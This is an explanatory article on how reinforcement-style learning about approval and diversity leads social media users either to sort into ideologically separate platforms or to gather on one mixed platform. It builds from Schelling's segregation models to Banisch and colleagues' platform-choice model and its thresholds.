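# How users' choice of social media platform can split opinion groups between rival platforms or gather them on one

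## Platforms, feeds and two ways a public can be arranged

Most people who post about politics online can choose among several services, and they tend to return to the ones where their posts are well received. When millions of people choose this way, they arrange the public across those services without anyone planning it.

In a segregated outcome, a country's left and right each have their own social media service. If the left posted on Bluesky and the right on Truth Social, the network that Donald Trump's media company launched in 2022, a left-leaning user could post for weeks without getting an answer from anyone on the right. The two camps can also share a dominant mixed platform, a very large service where they argue with each other, while a few small services survive around it, each with members from a single camp. For example, left and right might both use Facebook, alongside a site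 like Gab, a small network popular with the American far right. *The social dilemma of online segregation* (Banisch, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) derives both arrangements from one model in which users learn where their posts earn approval, and calls the large shared service a "mega-platform".

### The basic terms

A platform is an online space where people post and get reactions. It can be a whole service, such as X (formerly Twitter), or a community within one, such as a subreddit, one of the user-run forums that make up Reddit. This broad definition is useful because leaving one subreddit for another is much the same kind of choice as leaving X for Bluesky, only easier.

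A large platform's recommender, or feed algorithm, is the software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees. Recommenders work mostly from engagement, meaning measurable reactions to a post. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, lists clicks, likes, comments, reposts and viewing time among these reactions. Some platforms tune the software to put at the top whatever it predicts the user will engage with most, because advertisers pay for attention and companies reward their product teams for short-term gains in use. Moehring and colleagues add that a long comment is much better evidence of what a user values than a like or a pause while scrolling. But likes and replies also reward the person who wrote the post and affect whether that person posts there again.

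An echo chamber is a group of like-minded users within a platform who mostly meet their own views. *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2020) measures this by checking whether people interact mainly with others of the same leaning and whether information spreads mainly towards like-minded people. A group can meet one condition without the other. For example, left-wing users might often argue with right-wing users but share only left-wing news.

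*Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (2024) extends the idea of an echo chamber to whole platforms. It uses the term "echo platform" for a platform whose users are mostly like-minded and seldom encounter the other side. The two terms can overlap. A one-sided subreddit is an echo chamber to a researcher who studies Reddit as a single platform, and a small echo platform to one who treats each subreddit as a separate platform.

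Echo platforms form through platform sorting, in which users' politics and the platforms they use come to match. Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, model the term on "partisan sorting", political scientists' name for the process by which voters bring their party into line with their ideology. When a conservative who used to vote Democrat becomes a Republican, both parties grow more uniform, even though that voter's views may not have changed.

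### Changing minds, changing feeds and changing platforms

Discussions of online polarization often conflate three processes: people change their opinions, people on one platform see different posts, and people post on different platforms. To distinguish them, suppose 100 people post on a platform, 60 from the left and 40 from the right. If each left-wing poster scores −1 and each right-wing poster scores +1, the average score, called the platform opinion, is −0.2, a mild lean to the left.

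Suppose 30 of the 40 right-wing posters adopt left-wing views. The platform then has 90 posters on the left and 10 on the right, and its platform opinion is −0.8. If the same 30 people instead leave for another service without changing their minds, 60 posters remain on the left and 10 on the right, and the platform opinion is about −0.7. An observer could hardly tell persuasion from departure using these averages alone, and would need to follow individual accounts over time, or at least look at where the missing people went.

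In the last variant, all 100 users stay and keep their opinions, but the recommender starts to show left-wing posts to left-wing users and right-wing posts to right-wing users. The platform opinion is an average, so it remains −0.2 even though the two groups now rarely see each other's posts.

Most research on the subject has dealt with separation inside a platform, usually by looking for one-sided groups on services with mixed memberships. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025) describes the long dispute about what causes this separation. One side blames recommendation algorithms that narrow what people see, often without their noticing, and calls the result a "filter bubble". The other side blames users for seeking out agreeable sources and avoiding the rest, which researchers call selective exposure.

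Separation between platforms needs its own explanation because it depends on where users choose to post. In Banisch and colleagues' model, each user's opinion is fixed, and only the platform where they express it can change. People do sometimes change their minds, but this simplification shows how far separation can go when nobody does. Feeds still matter because they affect who sees a post, and therefore whether its author gets applause, abuse or silence. An author who gets only abuse or silence may try another platform.

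### Schelling's model of segregation

The idea that people can separate without wanting to is older than social media. The American economist Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, had in mind the separation of black and white residents in American cities, though he made the argument abstract enough to cover any two recognizable groups. (James Sakoda had reached similar insights in 1949, as Banisch and colleagues point out.)

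In his simplest example, Schelling wrote out a row of 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order, using a table of random numbers. Each symbol is a person, whose neighbourhood is the four people on either side. Everyone wants at least four of these eight neighbours to be of their own kind, and doesn't mind the other kind unless outnumbered by them. In the random row, 26 of the 70 people are unhappy. They move one after another, each to the nearest spot where at least half the neighbours are of their own kind.

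Every move changes both the neighbourhood a person leaves and the one they enter, so some people who were content lose a neighbour of their own kind and become unhappy. After the first round, eight people newly want to move. After the second, everybody is content and the row has turned into six solid blocks. On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbours are now of the same kind, and 30 of the 70 people have no neighbour of the other kind. Nobody was aiming for solid blocks or for an alternating row of stars and zeros, and everyone would have been equally content with the alternating row, where each person would have had exactly four like neighbours out of eight.

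How weak the preference can be and still produce segregation depends on the version of the model. Törnberg describes Schelling's result as near-complete segregation even when people want only 30% of their neighbours to be like themselves. Schelling's own trials, done by hand on a board, produced less segregation. When two groups of equal size wanted about one-third of their neighbours to be like themselves, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1, which he called slight separation. When they wanted one-half, the ratio was above 4 to 1. Later computer versions put the tipping point at about one-third, so there is fair agreement on where the change begins, but less on how much separation such a weak preference produces.

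Schelling also worked out a version without streets or next-door neighbours, which is closer to the situation on a platform. There is one area, and a person is either in it or out of it. He said it could also be a club, a church or a restaurant. Everyone inside cares about the overall ratio of the two groups. Each person leaves when the ratio passes their own limit and comes back when it falls below that limit.

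In his first case, one group has 100 people and the other 50. The typical member of either group will accept equal numbers, and the most tolerant will accept being outnumbered two to one. Many mixtures would satisfy everyone present, such as 25 from each group, but none of them lasts. Such a mixture attracts more people from outside, and sooner or later more of them come from one group than the other. The least tolerant members of the outnumbered group then leave, which worsens the ratio for those who stay, so more of them leave. This continues until only one group remains in the area.

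A second case has 100 people in each group and more tolerance, with the typical person willing to be outnumbered 2.5 to 1. A mixture of 80 and 80 is stable, but so are both one-sided states. If one group already fills the area, more than a quarter of the other group would have to arrive together to produce the mixture. The same people with the same preferences can therefore end up mixed or apart, depending on who was there at the start.

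Schelling warned that people's motives usually cannot be inferred from the overall pattern. If left and right post on different services, that does not show that either side wanted to be rid of the other. He also left organized separation out of his analysis. The clearest online example is a company closing a community or banning its members, which a model of free individual choice does not cover.

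### What is different online

*Tiebout Meets Schelling Online* (Lynham and Neary, 2021) models two groups choosing between two platforms which, unlike neighbourhoods with a fixed number of houses, have no limit on how many people can join. Everyone thinks the same platform is better. Each person gains from the presence of their own group and loses from the presence of the other. Complete separation is always stable in this model, because anyone who switched platforms alone would leave their own group and join only members of the other. Sharing the better platform can also be stable, provided that for each person the gain from their own group outweighs the loss from the other.

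In one numerical case, groups of 17 and 13 share a platform. A member of the smaller group gains 0.95 from each of 12 companions, or 11.4, and loses 0.45 for each of the 17 others, or 7.65, and so stays. If the dislike rose from 0.45 to 0.7, the loss would be 11.9 and that person would do better to leave, while members of the larger group would still gain more than they lost. Absolute numbers matter here as well as proportions, whereas for Schelling only the ratio counted.

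Opening an account on another platform is easy, but leaving the old one can be hard. Social media have a network effect, meaning a service becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Riederle (2026) writes in *How social media interoperability could restore user choice* that people who dislike X or Facebook stay because leaving would mean abandoning friends, colleagues or professional contacts. Mastodon, a network of more than 8,000 independently run servers that exchange posts with one another, is an exception. Its users can change servers and keep their followers, though they lose their handle and post history. On most services, a person who moves starts again from nothing, so moving is easy mainly for people who have little to lose or whose contacts move with them.

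Unlike a household, which lives in one place, a social media user can be on several platforms. Lynham and Neary assume that everyone is on one platform at a time, but the same person may read the news on X, argue on Reddit and post to friends on Facebook. Separation online is therefore a matter of degree. Two opinion groups may often read the same platforms but rarely post on the same ones.

The largest difference is probably the neighbourhood. Schelling's residents can see who lives around them, but on a platform with a recommender, the software selects a user's neighbours again each time they open the app. X released the code of its feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X's notes to the code describe a "For You" feed that mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from the rest of the network, and ranks both by the reactions it predicts.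 So two people on the same service can have quite different impressions of who else is there.

Törnberg argues that a feed showing people more of their own side might hold a mixed platform together. His simulation has 100 people in 20 online groups. At each step, one person meets ten random members of their group and moves to another group if too few of the ten agree with them. The groups separate by opinion when people require little more than 10% agreement, much less than in Schelling's version, because chance encounters can make people leave. In an evenly mixed group, the odds of meeting nobody like-minded among ten people are about 1 in 1,000, and the odds of meeting at most one are about 1 in 100. Over 100,000 steps, the second happens often enough to start a run of departures. The feed would make such discouraging encounters rarer, so fewer people would leave.

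This last step is only an argument, since the simulation contains no feed. The paper's title is also slightly overstated, because the simulated users do have a very weak preference for like-minded company. Törnberg himself doubts that the mechanism works where people follow individual accounts, as on X or Bluesky, because someone who unfollows an account changes their own feed and hardly anyone else's. That seems right for unfollowing, but it is less clear for people who quit a service entirely, because everyone who followed them then loses their posts.

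Two empirical questions remain. The first is what conditions lead opposed groups to separate platforms, and what conditions keep both on one large platform. The second is whether real users behave as the models assume, joining platforms where they find approval and leaving those where they do not.

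## A model in which users learn where their posts are rewarded

Unlike Schelling's residents, users in Banisch and colleagues' model cannot see a platform's mix of opinions in advance. They post, see how people react, and gradually return more often to the platforms where the reaction was good. Banisch, Jacob and colleagues (2024) first described the rules in a preprint, *A dynamical model of platform choice and online segregation*, and *Rationality and Society* published a longer version in March 2026. The rules are simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows how people who like a mixed platform can still end up leaving it.

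### Earlier models of social feedback

The rules come from social feedback theory, a family of models in which people keep expressing something when others approve and stop when others don't. Banisch and Olbrich (2017) set out the original version in *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*, where people learn which opinion to hold. Each of 100 simulated people keeps a score for each of two opinions and usually voices the higher-scoring one to a randomly chosen neighbour in a fixed network. A neighbour who agrees gives a reward of +1 and one who disagrees gives −1. The score of the opinion just voiced then moves a twentieth of the way towards that reward. One time in ten, people voice the opinion they favour less, which keeps both scores current. After 10,000 exchanges, the network had divided into regions whose members were increasingly convinced of one opinion, even though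 chains of neighbours connected everyone.

*Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers* (Banisch, Gaisbauer and Olbrich, 2022) describes a model in which people's opinions are fixed and they learn whether to speak at all. The model has a minority of 100 and a majority of 200, and each person has about 15 randomly chosen contacts. A minority member has about five allies and ten opponents, and learns that speaking up usually goes badly. Minority members end up speaking about 7% of the time and majority members more than 99%. If minority members have four times as many contacts with one another, either group can fall silent or both can keep talking, depending on the starting conditions. The paper also gives a biological reason for the learning rule. Some dopamine-producing neurons in the midbrain respond to the difference between expected and actual reward, and brain-imaging studies suggest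 that social approval acts on the same circuit.

The platform model keeps the fixed opinions and the option of silence, and adds a choice of places to speak.

### One round, step by step

Each user starts with a random opinion on a single issue, either +1 or −1, and keeps it for the whole run. Each user also has a value, Q, for each platform, which is the reward they have learned to expect from posting there. All Q values start at zero.

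In every round, each user either picks one platform or sits the round out. The chance of picking option k is

p(k) = exp(β × Q(k)) / [exp(β × Q(0)) + exp(β × Q(1)) + … + exp(β × Q(M))]

where M is the number of platforms and option 0 is silence, whose value always stays at zero. Economists and computer scientists call this the softmax rule. It makes the options with higher values more likely without ever ruling any option out. The number β sets how closely users follow their values: at β = 0 they choose blindly, and as β grows they almost always take the best option. Banisch and colleagues mostly use β = 8, which makes an option worth 0.1 more than another about 2.2 times as likely. (They call β the "exploration rate", which is confusing, since a higher β means less exploring.)

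Once everyone has chosen, the people who post in that round determine each platform's opinion, O. If 70 people on a platform post on the +1 side and 30 on the −1 side, its O is 0.4.

Users then collect two rewards. The approval reward is O multiplied by the user's own opinion. It equals the share of posters who agree with the user minus the share who disagree, so in this example it is +0.4 for someone on the larger side and −0.4 for someone on the smaller. The diversity reward is 1 − |O|, where |O| is the size of O regardless of sign. It is 1 when a platform splits evenly and 0 when everybody agrees, and everyone on the platform gets the same amount. The diversity weight, μ, sets the proportions of the mixture:

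r = (1 − μ) × O × own opinion + μ × (1 − |O|)

At μ = 0 only approval counts, and at μ = 1 only diversity.

Last comes the learning:

new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

With the learning rate α at 0.1, the value moves a tenth of the way from what the user expected to what the user got. Only the value of the platform just used changes, so someone who had a bad start on a platform may take a long time to notice that its mix has since improved.

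A round can be thought of as one occasion for posting. A user can choose one platform in this round and another in the next, so the model allows for people who are active on several platforms. Törnberg's simulated users also have fixed opinions, but they keep no record of past experience and pick their next group at random.

### A worked example

In one example, μ = 0.7, so users care more about diversity than about approval. The other settings are α = 0.1 and β = 8, and users can post on one of five platforms or stay silent. Before users have any experience, all six options have a value of zero, so users choose each with a probability of one in six, about 17%.

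Suppose two users with opposite opinions both pick the platform with the 70 to 30 split. The majority user gets 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for approval and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for diversity, a total of 0.54. The minority user gets −0.12 for approval and the same 0.42 for diversity, a total of 0.30. Their learned values for the platform rise from zero to 0.054 and 0.030.

In the next round, the majority user's weight for this platform is exp(8 × 0.054), or 1.54, against 1 for each of the other five options. Their chance of returning is therefore 1.54/6.54, about 24%. For the minority user it is 1.27/6.27, about 20%. Both are more likely to return than before, even though most people there disagreed with the minority user. The majority user's chance has risen nearly twice as much.

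If the split stayed at 70 to 30 and the other options stayed at zero, ten visits would raise these chances to 77% and 49%. The split tends to move, however. When majority users return at a higher rate, O rises, and the minority's next reward falls. The rewards at μ = 0.7 for different splits are:

| Split of posters | Platform opinion (size) | Reward on the larger side | Reward on the smaller side |
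|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 70 to 30 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 85 to 15 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 95 to 5 | 0.9 | 0.34 | −0.20 |

Users on both sides get their highest payoff when the platform is evenly split. As it tilts, everyone's payoff falls, but the smaller side's falls two and a half times as fast. At 85 to 15, posting from the smaller side is worth no more than staying silent. The smaller side's payoff simplifies to μ − |O|, so a given tilt lowers it by the same amount however much people value diversity. A higher μ only means that the platform can tilt further before minority users would rather be silent.

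Part of this steepness comes from how Banisch and colleagues define diversity. They present the diversity reward as the benefit of meeting opposing views, but the formula measures how evenly opinion on the platform is split. A lone dissenter among 99 opponents meets only opposing views and gets a diversity reward of 0.02. If the reward depended instead on the share of opponents a user meets, scaled so that an even split still gives 1, the minority user in the example would get 0.86 rather than 0.30 and would have more reason to come back than the majority user. A lone visitor to the other camp's platform would get more than anyone gets on their own camp's platform, so the camps would not stay separate.

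The published formula is probably closer to how people feel, since few people who enjoy arguing would enjoy being alone on their side. But the finding that people who mostly want diversity can get stuck in separate camps depends on this choice of formula.

### What the simulations produced

Banisch and colleagues ran these rules with 500 users, about 250 on each side, and five platforms.

When users cared only about approval (μ = 0), the two sides soon separated onto different platforms. At first almost all the −1 users gathered on one platform and almost all the +1 users on another. Each of the other three platforms leaned just as heavily to one side but had few users. These filled up slowly, because users who tried a small platform dominated by their own side found it as rewarding as the popular one. (The reward depends on proportions, not numbers, so the model has no network effect.) In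 the end the +1 users were spread evenly over three platforms and the −1 users over two. Some other runs ended with one side on a single platform and the other spread over four.

When users cared only about diversity (μ = 1), they had no reason to prefer one platform over another, so each of the five platforms kept about a fifth of the users.

At μ = 0.7, two runs with the same settings and starting values ended very differently. In one, two platforms drew most of the users and stayed balanced for up to 150 rounds. Then one drifted to the +1 side and the other to the −1 side, and after 400 rounds no mixed platform remained. In the other run, a single mixed platform became dominant. It leaned towards the +1 side between about rounds 100 and 300, then regained its balance and settled with more than 80% of all activity. The other four platforms stayed small and one-sided.

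The two runs differ only by chance. About 83 people land on each platform in the first round, and with so few people a platform will typically be off balance by about 0.1, or 55 to 45, by luck alone. These small imbalances affect who comes back, which in turn determines the next round's rewards. In a run at μ = 0.75, two large mixed platforms formed and began to drift towards opposite sides, but then one recovered and took over 80% of the activity while the other did not. Finding how high μ must be for each outcome to be possible, and for each to last, requires a separate analysis of the model's stable states.

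At μ = 0.7, users are better off on the dominant mixed platform, where the average reward is about 0.7, than in separate camps, where it settles at about 0.3 because people get full approval but no diversity. Everyone has the same preferences in both runs. Yet a user who left their camp alone to post among the opponents would get about −0.3, so nobody has a reason to go first. Banisch and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person does what works best individually and everyone ends up worse off than they could be. In Schelling's row of stars and zeros, by contrast, everyone was content with the solid blocks. The dilemma arises only when μ is above 0.5. Below that, separate camps give users the highest reward available, 1 − μ.

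People in the camps stay silent more often at μ = 0.7 than at μ = 0, where they want only approval. Under the softmax rule, someone choosing between two friendly platforms worth 0.3 each stays silent in about 4% of rounds. At μ = 0, where each platform is worth 1, the figure is about one round in 6,000.

The softmax rule also explains why small platforms survive next to a dominant one. A user who values the large platform at 0.7 and a small friendly one at 0.3 picks the large one about 25 times as often, but still visits the small one occasionally. The people on the small platforms are therefore probably mostly regular users of the large one who have dropped in. Banisch and colleagues call these places "extremist niches", but every user in the model holds an opinion of the same strength, so a small platform can be one-sided without its visitors being any more radical there than elsewhere.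 The model's small platforms are also a poor match for a site such as Gab, whose members may have left or lost their accounts on larger services.

### What the model assumes about opinions

Most earlier models of online polarization are about people changing their minds. Banisch and colleagues keep opinions fixed, partly to isolate the choice of platform. They also argue that beliefs change slowly while posting habits change fast, and they cite studies in which users' views on key issues stayed stable over long periods online. They add that a model of participation is easier to compare with platform data, which show where people post but seldom what they privately believe.

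One study cited for the model supports it only partly. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) placed 520 American Reddit users in six private forums to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Two forums paid people for commenting, two reminded them to be civil, and two did neither. Neither payment nor reminders made a difference to how political attitudes changed. Across all six forums, however, participants tended to move to the left, where most of the others already stood. Outside political events could explain the shift, since the experiment had no comparison group without discussions. But if people do move towards the majority around them, one-sided platforms would become more uniform because users change their minds as well as because dissenters leave, and the model would understate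 how one-sided platforms get.

The results of the same experiment fit the model's learning rule somewhat better. Participants whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes tended to write more comments the next day. Votes were not randomly assigned, so the pattern might arise partly because good or enthusiastic commenters both attract upvotes and keep writing. The experiment also involved returning to one forum, not choosing among several as in the model.

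### What it assumes about motives and feeds

Every user in the model has the same μ, but the Reddit experiment suggests that real people differ a good deal. Participants who found the discussions toxic or disrespectful were more likely never to comment. Among those who did comment, however, people who found the discussions toxic wrote more, as did people who felt further from the group's opinions. Disagreement seems to discourage some people and motivate others. A mixed population might therefore behave differently from one in which everybody has the same moderate taste for diversity, because a few people who enjoy arguing could stay as a minority after the rest had left. Their tone might also drive others away. Banisch and colleagues accept that users' motives vary and leave the question to later models.

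The model also leaves out some ordinary reasons for using a platform, such as keeping up with friends, ease of use and privacy. Its users disagree about only one issue, while two real users may disagree about immigration but agree about housing, and so have a reason to stay in touch. But an "opinion" in the model could also be a political identity or a tolerance for rude language, and a platform could be a single subreddit. Banisch and colleagues therefore suggest testing the model on Reddit, where people choose among many communities and get upvotes and downvotes in each.

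The model has no explicit recommender either. The reaction to a post depends only on who else is posting on the platform, as if all of them saw it and responded according to their opinions. Every minority user on a platform with a 70 to 30 split therefore gets the same reception. A real feed could show a minority user's post mainly to allies, who would approve of it, or mainly to opponents, who would not, so people with the same views could find the same platform welcoming or hostile. Banisch and colleagues suggest adding a personalized feed to the model, and experiments on real feeds give some idea of how much it might matter.

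The model also leaves out people who read without posting, because its platform opinion counts only those who post. In the Reddit experiment, 189 of the 520 people admitted never wrote a comment, although all had signed up for a discussion study. Such readers can still like posts, so if their views differ from those of the people who post, an author may get a warmer or colder reception than one would expect from the visible conversation.

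## When the model ends in separate camps and when on one platform

The two runs at μ = 0.7 had identical settings but opposite outcomes, so a few simulations cannot show which outcomes are possible at each diversity weight. Banisch and colleagues therefore simplify the model so that they can analyse it with equations. They keep two platforms, remove the option of silence, and treat each opinion group as one average user.

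### Two numbers and a map

A group's choice between two platforms depends only on how much more it values one than the other. Banisch and colleagues write ΔQ⁺ for the value the +1 group puts on platform 2 minus the value it puts on platform 1, and ΔQ⁻ for the same difference in the −1 group. A positive difference means the group prefers platform 2, and a negative one means it prefers platform 1. At β = 8, a group with a difference of 0.1 sends about 69% of its posts to platform 2, and a group with a difference of 0.5 sends 98%.

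Two equations describe how these preferences change:

rate of change of ΔQ⁺ = α × (r⁺(2) − r⁺(1) − ΔQ⁺)

rate of change of ΔQ⁻ = α × (r⁻(2) − r⁻(1) − ΔQ⁻)

Here r⁺(2) is the reward that a +1 user gets on platform 2, and the other rewards are written the same way. Each group's preference drifts towards the real difference in reward between the platforms. But the rewards depend on who posts where, which depends on both groups' preferences, so the two equations have to be solved together.

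In the equations, unlike in the full model, users learn the reward on both platforms, including the one they did not visit. Banisch and colleagues report that this assumption does not change the kinds of outcome that occur. When they simulated users who also learned both rewards, 10,100 runs with 1,000 users each ended very close to where the equations predicted.

A phase portrait plots these two numbers, with ΔQ⁺ on the horizontal axis and ΔQ⁻ on the vertical axis. Both groups prefer platform 2 in the top right corner and platform 1 in the bottom left. In the other two corners they prefer different platforms. The arrow at each point shows which way the preferences will move next. The preferences don't move at a fixed point, where each group's preference exactly matches the difference in reward. A fixed point is stable if the surrounding arrows lead back to it and unstable if they lead away.

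At μ = 0.7 the map has six stable points, and in two of them the groups prefer different platforms. Solving the equations at these two points gives each group a preference of about 0.59 for its own platform, so only about one post in 110 goes to the other group's platform.

The other four are versions of the dominant mixed platform. In one of them, the −1 group posts nearly everything on platform 2, while the +1 group posts about 95% there and 5% on platform 1. Platform 2 then has more than 97% of all posts, split about 51 to 49 between the groups, and about 99% of the posters on platform 1 are from the +1 group. There are four such points because either platform can be the large one and either group can supply most of the posters on the small one.

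The centre of the map, where nobody has a preference, is an unstable fixed point. Banisch and colleagues started 500 two-platform simulations there. All of them left it, and some runs ended at each of the six stable points.

A phase portrait covers only one value of μ. A bifurcation diagram puts μ on the horizontal axis and the position of every fixed point on the vertical axis, so the fixed points trace curves as μ rises. The model's thresholds are the values of μ where curves appear, vanish, or switch between stable and unstable.

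### Four ranges of the diversity weight

At β = 8 the diagram divides into four ranges.

| Diversity weight (μ) | Where the two-platform model can settle | Stable points |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.64 | Separate camps | 2 |
| About 0.64 to 0.79 | Separate camps or a dominant mixed platform | 6 |
| About 0.79 to 0.875 | A dominant mixed platform | 4 |
| Above 0.875 | Both groups spread evenly over both platforms | 1 |

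Between 0.5 and 0.64, separate camps are the only stable outcome, although everyone would be better off mixed. Between 0.64 and 0.79, the result depends on chance and on where users start. Above 0.875, users have no reason to prefer either platform, since both are equally mixed.

Users in separate camps get 2μ − 1 less than they would together on one platform, and this loss grows as they care more about diversity (higher μ). At μ = 0.6, they get 0.4 in separate camps instead of 0.6 on one platform. At μ = 0.75, where separate camps are still stable, they get 0.25 instead of 0.75.

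(One sentence in the 2024 preprint by Banisch and colleagues has separate camps remaining stable up to 0.875. The published version corrects this to 0.79. Between those two values the separated state still exists as a fixed point, but an unstable one.)

### When a minority leaves

Banisch and colleagues find the thresholds numerically, with software that tracks fixed points. The reward formula itself explains much of why they lie where they do. What follows is a reading of the formulas, not an argument that Banisch and colleagues make. With |O| for the size of the platform opinion, the rewards are:

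- on the smaller side of a mixed platform, μ − |O|
- on the larger side, μ + (1 − 2μ)|O|
- among one's own side only, 1 − μ
- alone among the other side, −(1 − μ)

A minority user does better on their own side's platform once μ − |O| falls below 1 − μ, which happens when |O| exceeds 2μ − 1. This is equivalent to the minority making up less than 1 − μ of the posters, so the limit is 40% at μ = 0.6, 30% at μ = 0.7 and 20% at μ = 0.8. Majority users never do better by leaving. When μ is above 0.5, their reward also falls as the platform tilts, but it never drops below the 1 − μ they would get in a camp of their own.

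Schelling did a similar calculation for neighbourhoods. If people in either group leave when their group makes up less than a quarter of the residents, mixtures between 25% and 75% last, and in more extreme ones the minority moves out. His residents behave like users with μ = 0.75, except that Schelling assumed the limit, whereas in this model it follows from the rewards.

If users always picked the best option, a mixed platform could last at any μ above 0.5. The threshold is higher because users sometimes pick a worse one. Suppose μ = 0.6 and nearly everyone posts on one balanced platform, but the +1 group also has a small platform of its own. The balanced platform is worth 0.6 to a +1 user and the small one 0.4. At β = 8, a +1 user still picks the small platform about 17% of the time. Users in the −1 group hardly ever do, because it is worth −0.4 to them.

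The large platform therefore loses 17% of its +1 posts and almost none of its −1 posts, which tilts it by about 0.09. The tilt cuts the +1 users' gap from 0.2 to 0.11, so about 30% of their posts now go to the small platform. That tilts the large platform further, the share rises to 45%, and the platform does not stay mixed. At μ = 0.7, only 4% of +1 posts go to the small platform at first, and the share settles at about 5%. The calculated dividing line is μ ≈ 0.64, which matches the published diagram.

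### Why nobody leaves a camp alone

A user who moves alone to the other camp's platform is no better off, however much they would enjoy a mixed platform, because one newcomer does not make it mixed. Users therefore switch only because of the randomness in the softmax rule.

A large enough group could move to the other camp's platform together and do as well there as on their old one. The newcomers would have to make up at least 1 − μ of the posters on the platform they join. If two equal camps each have one platform, this takes a fraction (1 − μ)/μ of one camp, or 43% at μ = 0.7 and two-thirds at μ = 0.6. Fewer are needed when the other camp is spread over several platforms. With 250 users on each side, the +1 side divided equally among three platforms, and μ = 0.7, about 36 users from the −1 side would be enough for one of those platforms, provided they all moved at once.

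Separate camps break up above μ = 0.79 because straying becomes common. A user who crosses alone sees their reward fall from 1 − μ to −(1 − μ), a loss of 2(1 − μ), which shrinks as μ rises. In the solution at β = 8, about one post in 3,000 lands on the wrong side at μ = 0.5, one in 110 at μ = 0.7, and one in 22 at μ = 0.79. When one platform gets more strays than usual, it becomes more mixed and therefore more rewarding to both groups, while the other platform becomes more one-sided. If strays are rare, the improvement is too small to keep the visitors, and the camps recover. Above 0.79, the more mixed platform attracts new visitors faster than earlier ones leave, and it ends up with nearly everybody.

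### Why two mixed platforms do not last

When users value diversity, only one platform survives in the model, though one might expect several mixed platforms to last. This result surprised Banisch and colleagues. They suggest that a small chance difference makes one platform more rewarding and that learning then amplifies the difference, but they say the exact mechanism needs more analysis.

A small difference between two platforms can start the split into separate camps. If two platforms are equally busy at μ = 0.8, but one leans slightly to the +1 side (O = 0.1) and the other slightly to the −1 side (O = −0.1), both give the same diversity reward. They differ only in approval, and a +1 user gets 0.04 more on the platform that leans their way. At β = 8, this is enough to send 58% of +1 posts there and 58% of −1 posts to the other platform. The tilt has grown from 0.1 to 0.16, and it will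 keep growing. At μ = 0.9, the advantage is only 0.02, and the same tilt shrinks to 0.08.

Each time users' expectations catch up with their rewards, a small imbalance is multiplied by about β × (1 − μ). Two mixed platforms can therefore last only if this product is below 1, so μ must be above 1 − 1/β. At β = 8, that limit is 0.875, the same value as the last threshold in the published diagram. A single dominant mixed platform avoids this problem because its rivals are all one-sided. At μ = 0.8, they give users a reward of 0.2, compared with 0.8 on the dominant platform.

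### The same users, started from opposite ends

When two outcomes are stable at the same μ, the one the system reaches depends on its history. Banisch and colleagues tested this in the full model, with 1,000 users and five platforms. In one experiment they started users on a dominant mixed platform by giving both groups high initial values for it. In the other they started users in separate camps. For each starting point, they ran the model 100 times at each of 51 values of μ between 0.5 and 1, with 4,000 rounds per run.

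A polarization index measures how far apart the platforms' opinions are in each result, giving busier platforms more weight. The index is 1 if the two groups post on entirely one-sided platforms and 0 if everyone posts on one balanced platform. If a balanced platform has 80% of the activity and one-sided platforms have the other 20%, the index is about 0.2.

In the full model, separate camps lasted until μ reached about 0.76, and the dominant mixed platform lasted until μ fell below about 0.6. The equations had predicted 0.79 and 0.64, so the range of μ where either outcome can last is about as wide in the full model but sits 0.03 to 0.04 lower. The agreement is good for equations that leave out silence and three of the five platforms.

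This dependence on the past is hysteresis. Suppose that users with μ = 0.7 share a mixed platform, and that during a bitter election campaign they come to care more about approval, so that μ drops to 0.55. The groups separate. When the campaign is over and μ returns to 0.7, they stay apart, although 0.7 was enough to keep them together before. To bring them back without any outside help, μ would have to rise above 0.76. (In the experiments μ stayed fixed during each run. The story about the campaign follows from the result that both states last at 0.7.)

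The two parts of the dilemma zone therefore need different remedies. Between about 0.6 and 0.76, one successful push onto a shared platform could be enough, because users would then choose to stay. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the groups would separate again once the push ended.

### How much the thresholds depend on the settings

Banisch and colleagues varied the settings of the experiment that starts from separate camps. With 5, 8 or 11 platforms, the camps broke up at nearly the same value of μ, and this threshold showed no trend with the number of platforms. Raising the learning rate α from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the threshold slightly.

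β matters a good deal more. They tried 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 and found that the less strictly users follow their learned values, the lower the μ at which separate camps break up. Solving the two equations gives these approximate thresholds:

| β | Separate camps break up above μ = | Users spread evenly above μ = |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
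| 12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Less careful users escape from separate camps more easily because they more often end up on the other side's platform by chance. In the simulations, the sharp transition almost disappears at β = 4, and the equations fit less well there. Below β = 4, choices are mostly random. The values 0.64 and 0.79 are for β = 8, not for social media in general. The order in which the outcomes appear as μ rises is more dependable than these values.

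### A dilemma that housing models already had

Banisch and colleagues argue that the social dilemma sets their model apart from the classical segregation models. This is true of Schelling's row of stars and zeros, but he also considered people who prefer integration and merely want to avoid being in the minority. He wrote that in a fully segregated area, "somebody has to move first and nobody will."

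Later models made this the central case. Zhang (2011), in *Tipping and Residential Segregation*, places black and white residents on a grid with no empty houses. Everyone is happiest when exactly half of their eight neighbours are of their own colour, and otherwise would rather be in the majority than the minority. Two residents at a time consider swapping houses and, apart from occasional mistakes, do so if it raises their combined satisfaction. A checkerboard pattern would make everyone as happy as possible, but the city spends almost all of its time completely segregated.

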